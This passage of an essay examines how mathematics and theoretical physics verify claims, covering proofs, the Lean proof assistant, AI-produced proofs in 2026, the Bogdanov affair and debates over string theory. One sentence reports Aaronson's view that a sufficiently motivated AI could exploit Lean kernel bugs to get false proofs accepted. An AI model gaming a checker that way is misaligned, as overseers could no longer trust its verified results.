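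Outsiders have interests too, and some can enforce their views. Boghossian and colleagues warn administrators against answering politicised scholarship from the left with politicised scholarship from the right. They cite Texas A&M University, which told a philosopher to remove passages of Plato from an introductory course, under new rules against advocating "race and gender ideology".

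## Mathematics: proof as a shared check

In mathematics, people can check an unusually large number of claims for themselves. A proof breaks an argument into steps, so a critic who doubts the conclusion has to find a step that fails. The author then has to repair that step or withdraw the proof, regardless of the author's fame or the critic's motives.

Favourable evidence is no substitute for proof. Multiplying any whole number from 0 to 39 by the next number up and adding 41 always gives a prime. Forty successes in a row would impress most scientists, but 40 × 41 + 41 equals 41 × 41, and one counterexample is enough to refute the rule.

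In July 2026 a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. The conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A calculation called the Jacobian determinant can show that a map never sends two neighbouring lists to the same result. The conjecture was that if the determinant is constant and nonzero, the map never sends any two lists to the same result, so it can always be reversed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the counterexample, a map in three variables found with the company's model Claude Fable.

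*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, sets out the map in three lines. Its third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2, this is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. At x = 0, y = 0, z = −1/4, it is also 0. The other two outputs also match at these two inputs, and a third input gives the same three outputs. Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes more algebra but no judgment, so nobody had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or the model. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

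Counterexamples can also reveal errors that referees missed. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that examined a 2020 method for releasing data without exposing the individuals in it. The agent built a three-item case in which the method's published privacy guarantee fails.

A shared check can also help a field accept work from people it would turn away if it judged them by reputation or position. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer in his late fifties at the University of New Hampshire, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart. Nobody had proved this for any fixed distance before. The journal, one of the most selective in mathematics, accepted the paper within five weeks.

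### Trusted authors and unread proofs

A proof may go unchecked even when anyone could check it. Around 2000, Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, discovered that a key lemma in a paper he had written in 1993 was wrong. Several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the error. He repaired the damage, but concluded that people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Mathematicians ration their reading by reputation, much as the readers in Kuhle's model do.

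A counterexample settles a dispute quickly only if other people can check it quickly. In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample to another of Voevodsky's results, published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991. Simpson had not found the faulty step in the original proof, and his own argument was also hard, so for a time it was unclear which side had made the mistake. Voevodsky continued to believe he was right until 2013.

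The Italian school of algebraic geometry went wrong on a larger scale. From about 1885 to 1935, a group centred on Rome and led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi studied algebraic surfaces, the shapes that polynomial equations define. Their classification of these surfaces still stands. But they relied on trained geometric intuition and often argued from a typical case without dealing with every degenerate one.

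David Mumford, who sorted out some of the school's claims in the 1960s, later described a decline from one leader to the next. In his account, Castelnuovo was fully rigorous, Enriques admitted that some of his proofs did not cover every case, and Severi began brilliantly but by the 1930s and 1940s was publishing books full of errors. In 1946, for example, Severi claimed to prove that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Other geometers later built surfaces with more, and in 1996 Wolf Barth found one with 65.

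Severi was also the most powerful mathematician in Fascist Italy, which probably discouraged younger colleagues from correcting him. But the trouble had started earlier, between friends. Enriques published a proof of a central theorem about surfaces in 1904, and Severi soon gave another. Henri Poincaré proved the theorem by different methods in 1910, but the two earlier, geometric proofs had gaps, and Enriques and Severi quarrelled about them for decades. Because the theorem was true, relying on it produced no errors that would have exposed the gaps.

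Outsiders to the school eventually rebuilt the subject. Oscar Zariski had trained in Rome under Castelnuovo, and while writing a survey of the school's results in 1935, he became convinced that many of its proofs were inadequate. He spent the following years reworking the field with modern algebra. Bartel van der Waerden and André Weil did similar work, and Weil's *Foundations of Algebraic Geometry* appeared in 1946. They could rebuild the subject because algebra gave them a standard that did not depend on the Roman geometers' intuition. If the taste of a school of critics or moral philosophers had slipped in the same way, their successors would have had much less to rebuild from.

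### Labels for speculation

In 1993 Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist, and Frank Quinn, a topologist, used the Italian school as a warning in their essay *Theoretical Mathematics*. Physicists working on string theory had begun to make striking mathematical predictions without proofs. Jaffe and Quinn welcomed such speculation but wanted it kept separate from proof, as physics separates theory from experiment. They wanted authors without a proof to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and most of the credit for a result to go to whoever proved it.

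Their argument was about incentives. If a famous mathematician announces a theorem with only a sketch of a proof, colleagues cannot safely build on it, but whoever supplies the missing proof will get little credit because everyone already attributes the theorem to the person who announced it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, admits doing this. After he had left academia and founded a machine-learning company, he put what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk as an informal remark, hoping that a younger mathematician would develop it. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's reason to write it up.

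One of Jaffe and Quinn's examples was William Thurston, whose geometrization programme had changed the study of three-dimensional spaces before he had published full proofs. Thurston replied in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that they should have started by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding. Proving theorems was only part of his own answer to that question.

Early in his career, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. He wrote them up in a conventional style that few outsiders could follow. Within a few years people were leaving the subject, and some told others to stay away because Thurston was cleaning it out. With geometrization, he therefore put his time into lecture notes, conversations and students so that others could learn to think as he did and prove things themselves, and many did.

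Thurston also argued that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think carefully and critically about ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments line by line. Mathematicians who share a good mental picture will notice when a claim doesn't fit it, even if the written proof looks fine. Voevodsky's seminars show that this can fail among able people, and the Italian geometers made errors despite sharing a picture. Still, Thurston's account explains how mathematicians produced a mostly reliable literature from proofs that leave out many steps.

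The exchange did not produce a system of labels. Michael Atiyah, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, agreed with many of Jaffe and Quinn's details but found their tone too authoritarian. One side also wanted labels so that readers would know which results they could rely on, while the other wanted explanations that would help readers use those results. In 1994 a correct proof usually provided some assurance and some explanation, because at least one person had to understand it to write it.

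### The Kepler conjecture and the limits of refereeing

In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof that no referee could read in full. It addressed Johannes Kepler's 1611 suggestion that nobody can pack equal spheres more densely than greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The proof consisted of some 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The computer had to rule out thousands of possible local arrangements, each by a long calculation.

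The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees would never be able to, because they had "run out of energy". The journal published a shortened version in 2005. It had accepted a theorem partly on expert judgment, which is awkward for a mathematics journal, though history journals normally rely on such judgment.

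Hales wanted more than 99% certainty. In 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the entire proof so that a computer could check the logic as well as the arithmetic. He expected it to take about 20 years of labour. He and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original, none of them fatal, and on 10 August 2014 they announced that the formal proof was complete. The 2017 paper describing it has 22 authors. One part of the check took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

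### The abc dispute

The most serious breakdown of agreement in recent mathematics was over the abc conjecture, and had little to do with computers. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor where a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. Roughly, the conjecture is that exceptions as marked as this are rare. More precisely, only finitely many exceptions remain if the product is raised to any fixed power greater than 1.

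On 30 August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four papers totalling more than 500 pages that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They used a theory of his own, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), with so much new vocabulary that few specialists got far into the papers. A small group, mostly close to Mochizuki, studied them for years and declared them correct. Most other number theorists neither accepted the proof nor refuted it.

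In March 2018 Peter Scholze of Bonn, who won a Fields Medal that summer, and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent most of a week in Kyoto discussing the papers with Mochizuki. They traced their difficulty to Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki's argument compares quantities measured in several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that if the copies are matched up consistently, the crucial inequality no longer yields anything useful. Mochizuki replied that their simplifications had turned his theory into a different one, because they treated copies that have to stay separate as identical.

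Although both sides had the same text, agreed on which step was at issue, and had days to talk, they could not agree on what the objects in that step were. Proof should settle this kind of dispute, but a step counts as valid only relative to definitions that both sides understand in the same way.

Publication did not settle the dispute either. The papers appeared in 2021 in a journal that Mochizuki's own institute publishes and he edited, though he took no part in handling them. Many number theorists outside his circle still treated the result as unproved. In his 2025 *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki still called the objections misunderstandings. In August 2026, Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* described an entrenched conflict that divided the field.

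Mochizuki's supporters are now seeking a check by computer. On 31 March 2026 the ZEN Mathematics Center, a Japanese institute, announced the LANA project, which had been under way since autumn 2023. Its goal is to write the main theorems of IUT's parent subject in a form that a computer can verify, and then to test IUT itself. The center acknowledges that IUT has not won a consensus among mathematicians worldwide.

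How much the project could settle depends on what it completes. The abc conjecture can be stated in a few lines using only ordinary whole numbers, so both sides would have to accept a full computer-checked proof of it. But the statement of Corollary 3.12 uses Mochizuki's own concepts, so critics could accept a computer-checked proof of it and still deny that the definitions make the result useful. If the project stalls, his supporters could blame the difficulty of the translation.

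### How Lean checks a proof

LANA uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. A user writes definitions and the statement of a theorem in Lean's programming language, then supplies a proof, which may come from a person, an AI model or both. Lean turns the proof into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the chain only if every step follows by fixed rules. The proof's author and elegance don't affect the result, and the kernel rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects a nonsensical one.

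Ordinary proofs need a lot of rewriting to reach this standard. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that human authors skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier papers, whereas Lean needs every step and its library covers only a small part of mathematics. Mathematicians expected formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had done it.

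Users still have to trust the kernel. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) notes that past kernel bugs have allowed proofs that 0 equals 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit the remaining weaknesses, and he wants them fixed urgently. One remedy is to run the same proof through separately written checkers. The Lean project's timeline records the launch of a public benchmark for such checkers in 2026. Checkers written by different programmers are less likely to share a bug, though they would still share any flaw in the underlying logic.

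Extra assumptions can also hide a gap in a proof. A file may prove a theorem only by assuming another claim that is unproved, and a hurried reader may report it as a full proof. The university course notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teach students to run a command that lists the axioms behind a result, and to tell a finished proof from a conditional one.

Even with a perfect kernel and no hidden assumptions, Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many pairs of primes at most 2 apart, a famous claim far stronger than Zhang's. They write that for every number N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, such that p − q is at most 2. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 101 − 997 is 0. Any two different primes larger than N therefore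 satisfy the condition if p is the smaller one. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of this statement, which is trivial but could be mistaken for the famous claim.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because people read it, discuss it, reuse it and find other proofs of it. They argued that nobody would do this for long, tedious proofs that computer programs are correct. Lean has weakened that argument, since no one has to read a proof that its kernel has checked. But people still need to read the statement and its definitions, and a faulty definition may go unnoticed for a long time if nobody uses or discusses the theorem.

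### The AI proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of papers covering most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372. OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% had complete Lean proofs. Within days the company withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics.

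Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the withdrawn papers, in algebraic geometry, contained a misplaced minus sign. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, could not find a specific flaw in several papers in his area because they were too vague to count as proofs. Such papers are harder to criticize than ones with a definite error. One topologist complained that mathematicians now had to check everything or concede that all the conjectures were proved, and that they did not have the resources to correct the record. Twelve referees had needed four years to be nearly sure of Hales's proof, and this release contained 722 papers.

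Formal proofs removed most of the burden of checking. Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine that human experts still have to read the Lean code to establish that it states the right theorem. He said some of the formal statements appeared to be weaker than the claims in the papers, or to cover only parts of them, though he had not confirmed this himself. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

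Some results were correct but nearly unreadable. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even a slight improvement on the standard approximation methods is computationally infeasible. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) printed the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the construction completely new, but the paper was so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She had to ask a model exactly what one component was supposed to do, and it combined claims scattered across the paper to answer. She had never doubted the conjecture, though many of her colleagues had, and the Lean proof confirmed it before people understood the argument.

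In November the gap between checking and understanding widened further. Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the most famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish. Aaronson observed that no AI result with a Lean proof had yet needed retracting, while several without one had. This record covers only a short period, and a faulty formal statement might go unnoticed for longer. Even so, it is good evidence that formal checking stops ordinary errors such as the minus sign.

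Mathematicians can sometimes find an explanation afterwards, as Tao did for the Jacobian counterexample. Its formula at first looked like a miracle because about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to vanish at once. Tao starts with a typical cubic expression, which is a product of three simple factors and can be split into one factor and a remaining pair in three ways. A map that multiplies a single factor by a pair therefore sends three different inputs to the same cubic, though it sends neighbouring inputs to different ones. This explains where the three matching lists come from. One later step still seems miraculous to Tao, who can verify it by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

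### A correct theorem and a working attack

A result can be correct and clearly stated without settling what anyone should do about it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four machine-checked papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some new encryption systems designed to resist future quantum computers rely on certain problems about these grids being hard to solve. The main paper gave a quantum algorithm that, as the problems get larger, solves some of them much faster than cryptographers had thought possible.

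Users want to know whether a new attack is faster at the problem size they have installed, but a theorem may show only that it is faster once the problem is large enough. Suppose, using figures invented to show the pattern, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2 to the power 10 × (log₂ n)². At n = 4,096, the old attack needs 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one needs only 2¹⁴⁴⁰. At n = 256, the old attack needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one needs 2⁶⁴⁰, so the new one is far slower.

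In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) explains that the relevant size in the standard systems is 256, 512 or 1,024, much too small for the speed-up to apply. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reached the same conclusion in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the two main US standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Stronger versions of these standards also use more components of size 256 rather than larger components, and the speed-up appears when the components get larger.

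The panel also made judgments that no calculation could settle. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but did not know whether they would make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new systems, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support and to make each scheme easy to replace. It asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. This record would help outsiders judge whether a failure to break a system is reassuring.

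Members of the panel had received the results on 16 November, so this took two weeks. They could be quick because cryptographers agree to judge whether a threat is practical by the number of operations needed to break a key of a given size. Most fields have no comparable number for judging whether a correct result matters. Researchers who turn questions about AI behaviour into theorems will face this difficulty too.

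Public accounts sometimes confused the two questions. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) repeated the company's statement that there was no real-world risk to present security. De Millo, who now keeps a record of exaggerated claims about verification, complained in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that news coverage described the work as cracking advanced encryption. He added that a formal proof does not establish every claim in the accompanying paper.

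### What is scarce when proofs are cheap

Almost five thousand mathematicians, including 25 Fields medallists, have signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Its central argument is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (quoted in Goedecke, 2026, *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*). The signers fear that mass production of true and false statements could damage the conditions that produce new ideas. An AI company would then be repeating what happened with the young Thurston in foliations, where other mathematicians left the field after he proved many results quickly.

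Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls the idea of a mathematics devoted to shared understanding a fairy tale. He argues that mathematicians have always given the greatest rewards to whoever first proved a theorem, and much less to those who found a nicer proof or explained an old one well. In his view, AI companies have taken that culture to its extreme. He seems right about the rewards, and Jaffe and Quinn's proposals would have strengthened them. But a field can reward new proofs as a sign of understanding. When only people could prove hard theorems, a new proof was good evidence that its author understood something others did not, but it is no longer good evidence when the author can get the proof from a machine.

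This affects how mathematicians give each other credit. Goedecke distinguishes solving puzzles from inventing concepts. Anyone can see that someone has solved a famous puzzle, but it may take years to learn whether a new concept is worth having. As an example, he invents the "Goedecke set", the numbers whose digits add up to a prime, and asks why anyone should care about it. Lean could verify any number of theorems about such sets without showing whether the concept is worthwhile. Hiring committees used to avoid some of this difficulty by counting solved problems, but they will now have to judge concepts and explanations more directly.

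In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026), a doctoral student who opposes any use of LLMs, wants to redefine a mathematician as someone who works on human understanding of mathematics, and to change how people earn credit accordingly. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Paul Erdős's problems, has reorganised it to draw attention to why results are true, because visitors had begun to treat the list as a scoreboard. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) stresses a different remaining task, deciding which mathematics is interesting enough to do and talk about. He urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it.

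Colleagues can test whether someone understands a proof by asking them to answer questions about it, adapt it or teach it. It is harder to test whether a question is interesting. Two mathematicians who agree about every proof may never agree about which questions deserve attention, and Lean can't settle their disagreement because it only checks whether proofs are correct.

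## Theoretical physics: judging theories ahead of experiment

A physicist can prove a theorem about a theory's equations and still not know whether the equations describe the world. Experiments normally settle that, but some theories concern things that no instrument can come close to detecting. String theory, for example, treats particles as vibrating strings, usually about 10⁻³⁵ metres long. With the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, physicists can examine distances down to about 10⁻²⁰ metres. To see the strings directly, they would need an instrument about a thousand trillion times finer. Meanwhile, they have to decide which papers on string theory to publish and how many string theorists to hire.

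### Checks that need no experiment

Physicists can check whether a theory contradicts itself. In quantum theory the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so a theory that really makes them add up to 1.2 is wrong. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that a contradiction threatening string theory cancels out in certain versions, and many physicists then took up the theory. But plenty of consistent theories are false. For example, a law in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance contains no contradiction, but planets would have no stable orbits under it.

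A new theory should also reproduce known results in the conditions where people have tested them. Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is ½mv². At speeds well below the speed of light c, Einstein's formula is very nearly ½mv² × (1 + ¾v²/c²). For a car at 30 metres per second, the extra term changes the energy by less than one part in 100 trillion, so Einstein's theory passes, but so would a theory with 2 or 5 in place of the ¾. This check rules out theories that conflict with what physicists already know, but it often can't distinguish between theories that differ only in untested conditions.

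Repeating a calculation does not always catch mistakes. To predict how strongly a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, acts as a magnet, physicists add up many small contributions. In the 1990s two groups calculated one of these contributions and agreed that it was negative. In 2001 Marc Knecht and Andreas Nyffeler found that its main part was positive. Both groups then found errors in their own work, including one caused by a sign convention in a computer algebra program.

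Agreement between calculations is more convincing when the methods differ. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole has an entropy equal to a quarter of its surface area in natural units. This entropy measures how many hidden arrangements the black hole could be in. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted arrangements of strings for certain idealised black holes and got the same factor of one quarter. An arithmetic error is unlikely to produce that match. But nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, so both methods could still rest on a false assumption.

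All these checks require a theory definite enough to calculate with, so referees can find a paper that is too vague to test harder to judge than one that fails.

### The Bogdanov affair

Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, twin brothers who had presented science programmes on French television, earned doctorates from the University of Burgundy. Grichka received his in mathematics in 1999. Igor's examiners failed him the same day, but his advisers later agreed that he could have the degree if he published three or four papers in peer-reviewed journals. He did, and received a doctorate in physics in July 2002. According to *The Bogdanoff Affair* (Baez, 2010), at least five journals accepted the brothers' papers, including the well-regarded *Annals of Physics* and *Classical and Quantum Gravity*.

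The Bogdanov brothers claimed to describe the initial singularity, the point of zero size from which the universe is supposed to have expanded. One of their main ideas was that physics there becomes "topological", meaning that only the overall shape of space matters, not distances. Physicists weight each state of a hot system by e^(−βH), where H is the state's energy and β shrinks to zero as the temperature rises. The weight is 1 in a topological theory, because H is typically zero, and it is also 1 at infinite temperature, because β is zero whatever H is. The brothers treated these two cases as more or less the same. By that reasoning, a hot enough box of gas would also become a topological theory, even though its molecules would still have different energies.

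One referee for *Classical and Quantum Gravity* rated the paper "Sound, original and of interest" but called this step crucial and asked for more support for it. The other referee listed only misprints, such as stray letters and inconsistent commas in the references. The brothers sent a longer version that still supported the step poorly, but the first referee found it much better, and the journal accepted it in August 2001. The journal later said it regretted publishing the paper. Kuperberg (2002) posted that statement in *If not a hoax, it's still an embarassment*, and the brothers replied by posting the referee reports.

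Igor's examiners relied on those referees. In *French TV Stars Rock the World of Theoretical Physics* (Monastersky, 2002), one examiner, Jacobus Verbaarschot, said that nobody on the committee deeply understood the ideas, so they left the finer points to the journals. Roman Jackiw of MIT, who also approved the thesis, said he had looked for some originality and some familiarity with the jargon. The doctorate therefore added little independent judgment to the journals' approval. According to *Nature*, Verbaarschot's written report had ranked the thesis among the best he had seen in recent years, but he told Monastersky that examiners gave the mark Igor received only to the worst students.

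In a report that Baez (2004) posted in *The Bogdanov Affair*, the referee Eli Hawkins advised *Journal of Physics A* to reject a paper on the thermal state of the early universe, and wrote that no journal should publish it. The *Chinese Journal of Physics* published it anyway. Authors can keep submitting a rejected paper until a journal accepts it. If each journal has a 20% chance of accepting a bad paper and they judge independently, an author who tries five has a 67% chance of getting it published.

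In October 2002 a rumour spread that the Bogdanov brothers had staged a hoax like the one Alan Sokal had played on a cultural studies journal. They denied it, and the physicist who had started the rumour apologised, but by then people had begun to read their papers. John Baez, a mathematical physicist who worked on some of the same topics, opened an online discussion with *Physics bitten by reverse Alan Sokal hoax?* (2002) and asked the brothers what particular sentences meant. One paper claimed that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings is always "aligned with the initial singularity". Baez objected that the big bang happened everywhere, not at some point that a pendulum could line up with. In *Dialog with the Bogdanovs (Part 2)*, the brothers agreed that it happened everywhere, and Baez replied that the claim was then at best empty, since any plane would pass through a place where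 it happened.

Most physicists who commented came to think the papers were nonsense, and an internal report by the CNRS, France's national research agency, later found that the theses had no scientific value. Informal opinion was more accurate here than formal review, but readers had an easier task because the rumour had led them to expect nonsense, while referees usually assume that authors are serious. Still, *Nature* found few theorists who were completely certain, and Jackiw went on defending the thesis.

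In September 2002, before the rumour, the journal's editorial board had also correctly concluded that the paper should not have appeared, but it told the public only after readers complained. Other physicists had mostly ignored the brothers' work, which by November had a single citation, in an unpublished manuscript by someone outside academia. This neglect limited the damage but did not prevent the university from awarding the degrees. It is also weak evidence about quality, because readers neglect many good papers too.

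Frank Wilczek, who had recently become editor of *Annals of Physics*, responded by having board members do most of the reviewing. He told Monastersky that physicists dislike admitting that they don't understand something, especially if it is fashionable. When a theory explains some phenomenon, people can tell it is good work without following every detail. Without such an explanation, Wilczek said, "it's really tough to judge".

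### String theory and its critics

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thought the Bogdanovs had got away with their papers because standards had slipped across theoretical physics. He mainly criticized string theory. A vibrating string can behave like many different particles, including one that would carry gravity, so a single theory might cover all the known forces. But the strings need extra dimensions of space, and by a common estimate these can curl up in about 10⁵⁰⁰ ways, each giving different physics. Woit believes this makes it impossible to get a real prediction from the theory.

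In 2006 Woit published *Not Even Wrong* and the physicist Lee Smolin, who had worked on string theory, published *The Trouble with Physics*. Both argued that string theorists had come to dominate their field and were judging their own success. In a review also called *The Trouble With Physics*, Woit explains that Smolin thought the fast, competitive style of particle physics worked well while new experiments kept correcting the fashions. Once experiments stopped producing surprises, fashion depended on the tastes of a few prominent people.

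Hiring could keep such a fashion going. Universities often wanted 10 to 15 letters about a candidate for a permanent post, and a few unfavourable ones could be enough for a rejection. A candidate with an unusual research topic might not find that many people competent to comment. When Smolin was looking for his first job, a friend warned him that employers could not rank him against other candidates unless he worked on the same problems. Smolin also complained that the major string theory conferences never invited people who worked on alternatives.

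One of Smolin's examples is easier to check than these stories. Physicists calculate in string theory by successive approximations, and the theory is useful only if each step gives a finite answer. Smolin found that many string theorists thought this had been proved, but the best proof then available, by Eric D'Hoker and Duong Phong, covered only the first two levels of correction. The belief had evidently spread among people who had not looked at the proof, much as mathematicians relied on Voevodsky's faulty lemma.

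Other evidence fits Smolin and Woit's account less well. In *Strung Out*, a review of both books, Lindley recalls that until the mid-1980s string theorists were a handful of mavericks who had trouble finding posts. They took over a field that had once shunned them, so social pressure alone can't explain their success. Physics Today's review of *Not Even Wrong* faulted Woit for relying on straw men and digressions, including the Bogdanov affair, which involved papers that had little to do with string theory. Smolin's observations about hiring are consistent with a dominant group protecting a mistake, but also with one recognising good work.

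The cosmologists Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, proposed a stricter standard, under which a theory is science only if its supporters can name some possible evidence that would make them abandon it. They gave the example of supersymmetry, which is central to string theory and predicts an undiscovered partner for every known kind of particle. The LHC had found none, but supporters could always answer that the partners were too heavy for it to produce. Ellis and Silk suggested that journals move speculative work into other categories, such as mathematical cosmology, and that physics departments reconsider how far such work dominated them.

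Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* points out that this standard would disqualify most of the leading theories of the previous 40 years. It works best against claims that no observation could contradict. Ellis and Silk say the multiverse, a supposed collection of universes in which every combination of physical constants occurs somewhere, is such a claim. The standard is less helpful with a theory that somebody might test in 2100, because a department has to decide now whether to hire people to work on it.

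### Dawid's three arguments

The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before any test, but in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) he denies that such reasons can ever be conclusive. Ellis and Silk had read him as making a stronger claim, that string theory should count as valid. By "confirmation" Dawid means anything that raises the probability that a theory's predictions will hold. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, objects that few people outside this branch of philosophy use the word in that sense, and that society values science because it produces reliable theories. Dawid's standards are also stricter than his critics sometimes suggest. He doubts, for example, that a theory deserves more trust because it leads to new mathematics, since a theory of a world more complicated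 than ours might lead to even more.

Dawid's no-alternatives argument is that if scientists have looked long and hard for another theory that solves a problem and found none, perhaps few others exist, and the one they have is more likely to be right. Suppose a physicist gives a 20% chance to there being hardly any alternatives. A search would find none 90% of the time if that is true, and 30% of the time if there are many. A failed search then raises the probability from 20% to 43%. But if the problem is so hard that a search would miss existing alternatives 80% of the time, a failed search raises it only to 22%. Dawid accepts that scientists may simply not have been clever or diligent enough to find an alternative.

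Daniele Oriti, who works on quantum gravity, the problem string theory is supposed to solve, rejects the starting point in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017). He says that there are always several competing ideas, and that physicists get down to one by, for example, requiring a theory to unify all the forces or ignoring ideas that few people have developed. A claim of "no alternative" then mostly reflects what the field already agrees on, and treating it as evidence strengthens that agreement. Fewer people will work on the alternatives, so they will stay undeveloped and look even less like alternatives. A physicist quoted in Scientific American's *Science Is Not about Getting More "Likes"* explicitly treated agreement as evidence, saying that certain untested ideas must be true "because thousands of physicists believe in them".

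Dawid's meta-inductive argument would help with the worry about clever scientists. If theories that physicists trusted on similar grounds usually passed their tests later, then physicists are probably good at searching. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get mass. Nearly all particle physicists trusted it before the LHC found a Higgs boson in 2012. But a few successes do not give a success rate. As Oriti says, someone would have to count the failures too and show that the non-empirical reasons had persuaded physicists. Ellis and Silk list several attractive theories that experiments refuted, including SU(5), which aimed to unify three of the forces. It is also unclear which earlier theories string theory resembles. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) finds the comparison with general relativity and the standard model of particle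 physics awkward.

The argument from unexpected explanation applies when physicists develop a theory for one problem and find that it solves others. This would be a surprising coincidence if there were far more possible theories than problems, but not if there were only a few, because each would have to solve many problems. String theory's black hole calculation is an example. But the problems may be connected in some deeper way, so that other theories could solve them too. Loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory, also gives the entropy as a quarter of the area, once physicists choose the right value for one adjustable number. They could learn this only because some of them had developed loop quantum gravity.

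Dawid concedes that none of the three arguments is strong alone, and he thinks string theory needs all of them. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) sets the general minimum at two. Combining the arguments helps only if they don't all depend on the same people's judgment of what counts as a serious alternative, a relevant precedent or a real explanation. Oriti's remedy is for physicists to develop rival theories even when they have a clear favourite. This takes money and talent, but Dawid's supporters also have reason to want it, because failing to find alternatives is weak evidence unless people have seriously looked for them.

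### The 750 GeV bump

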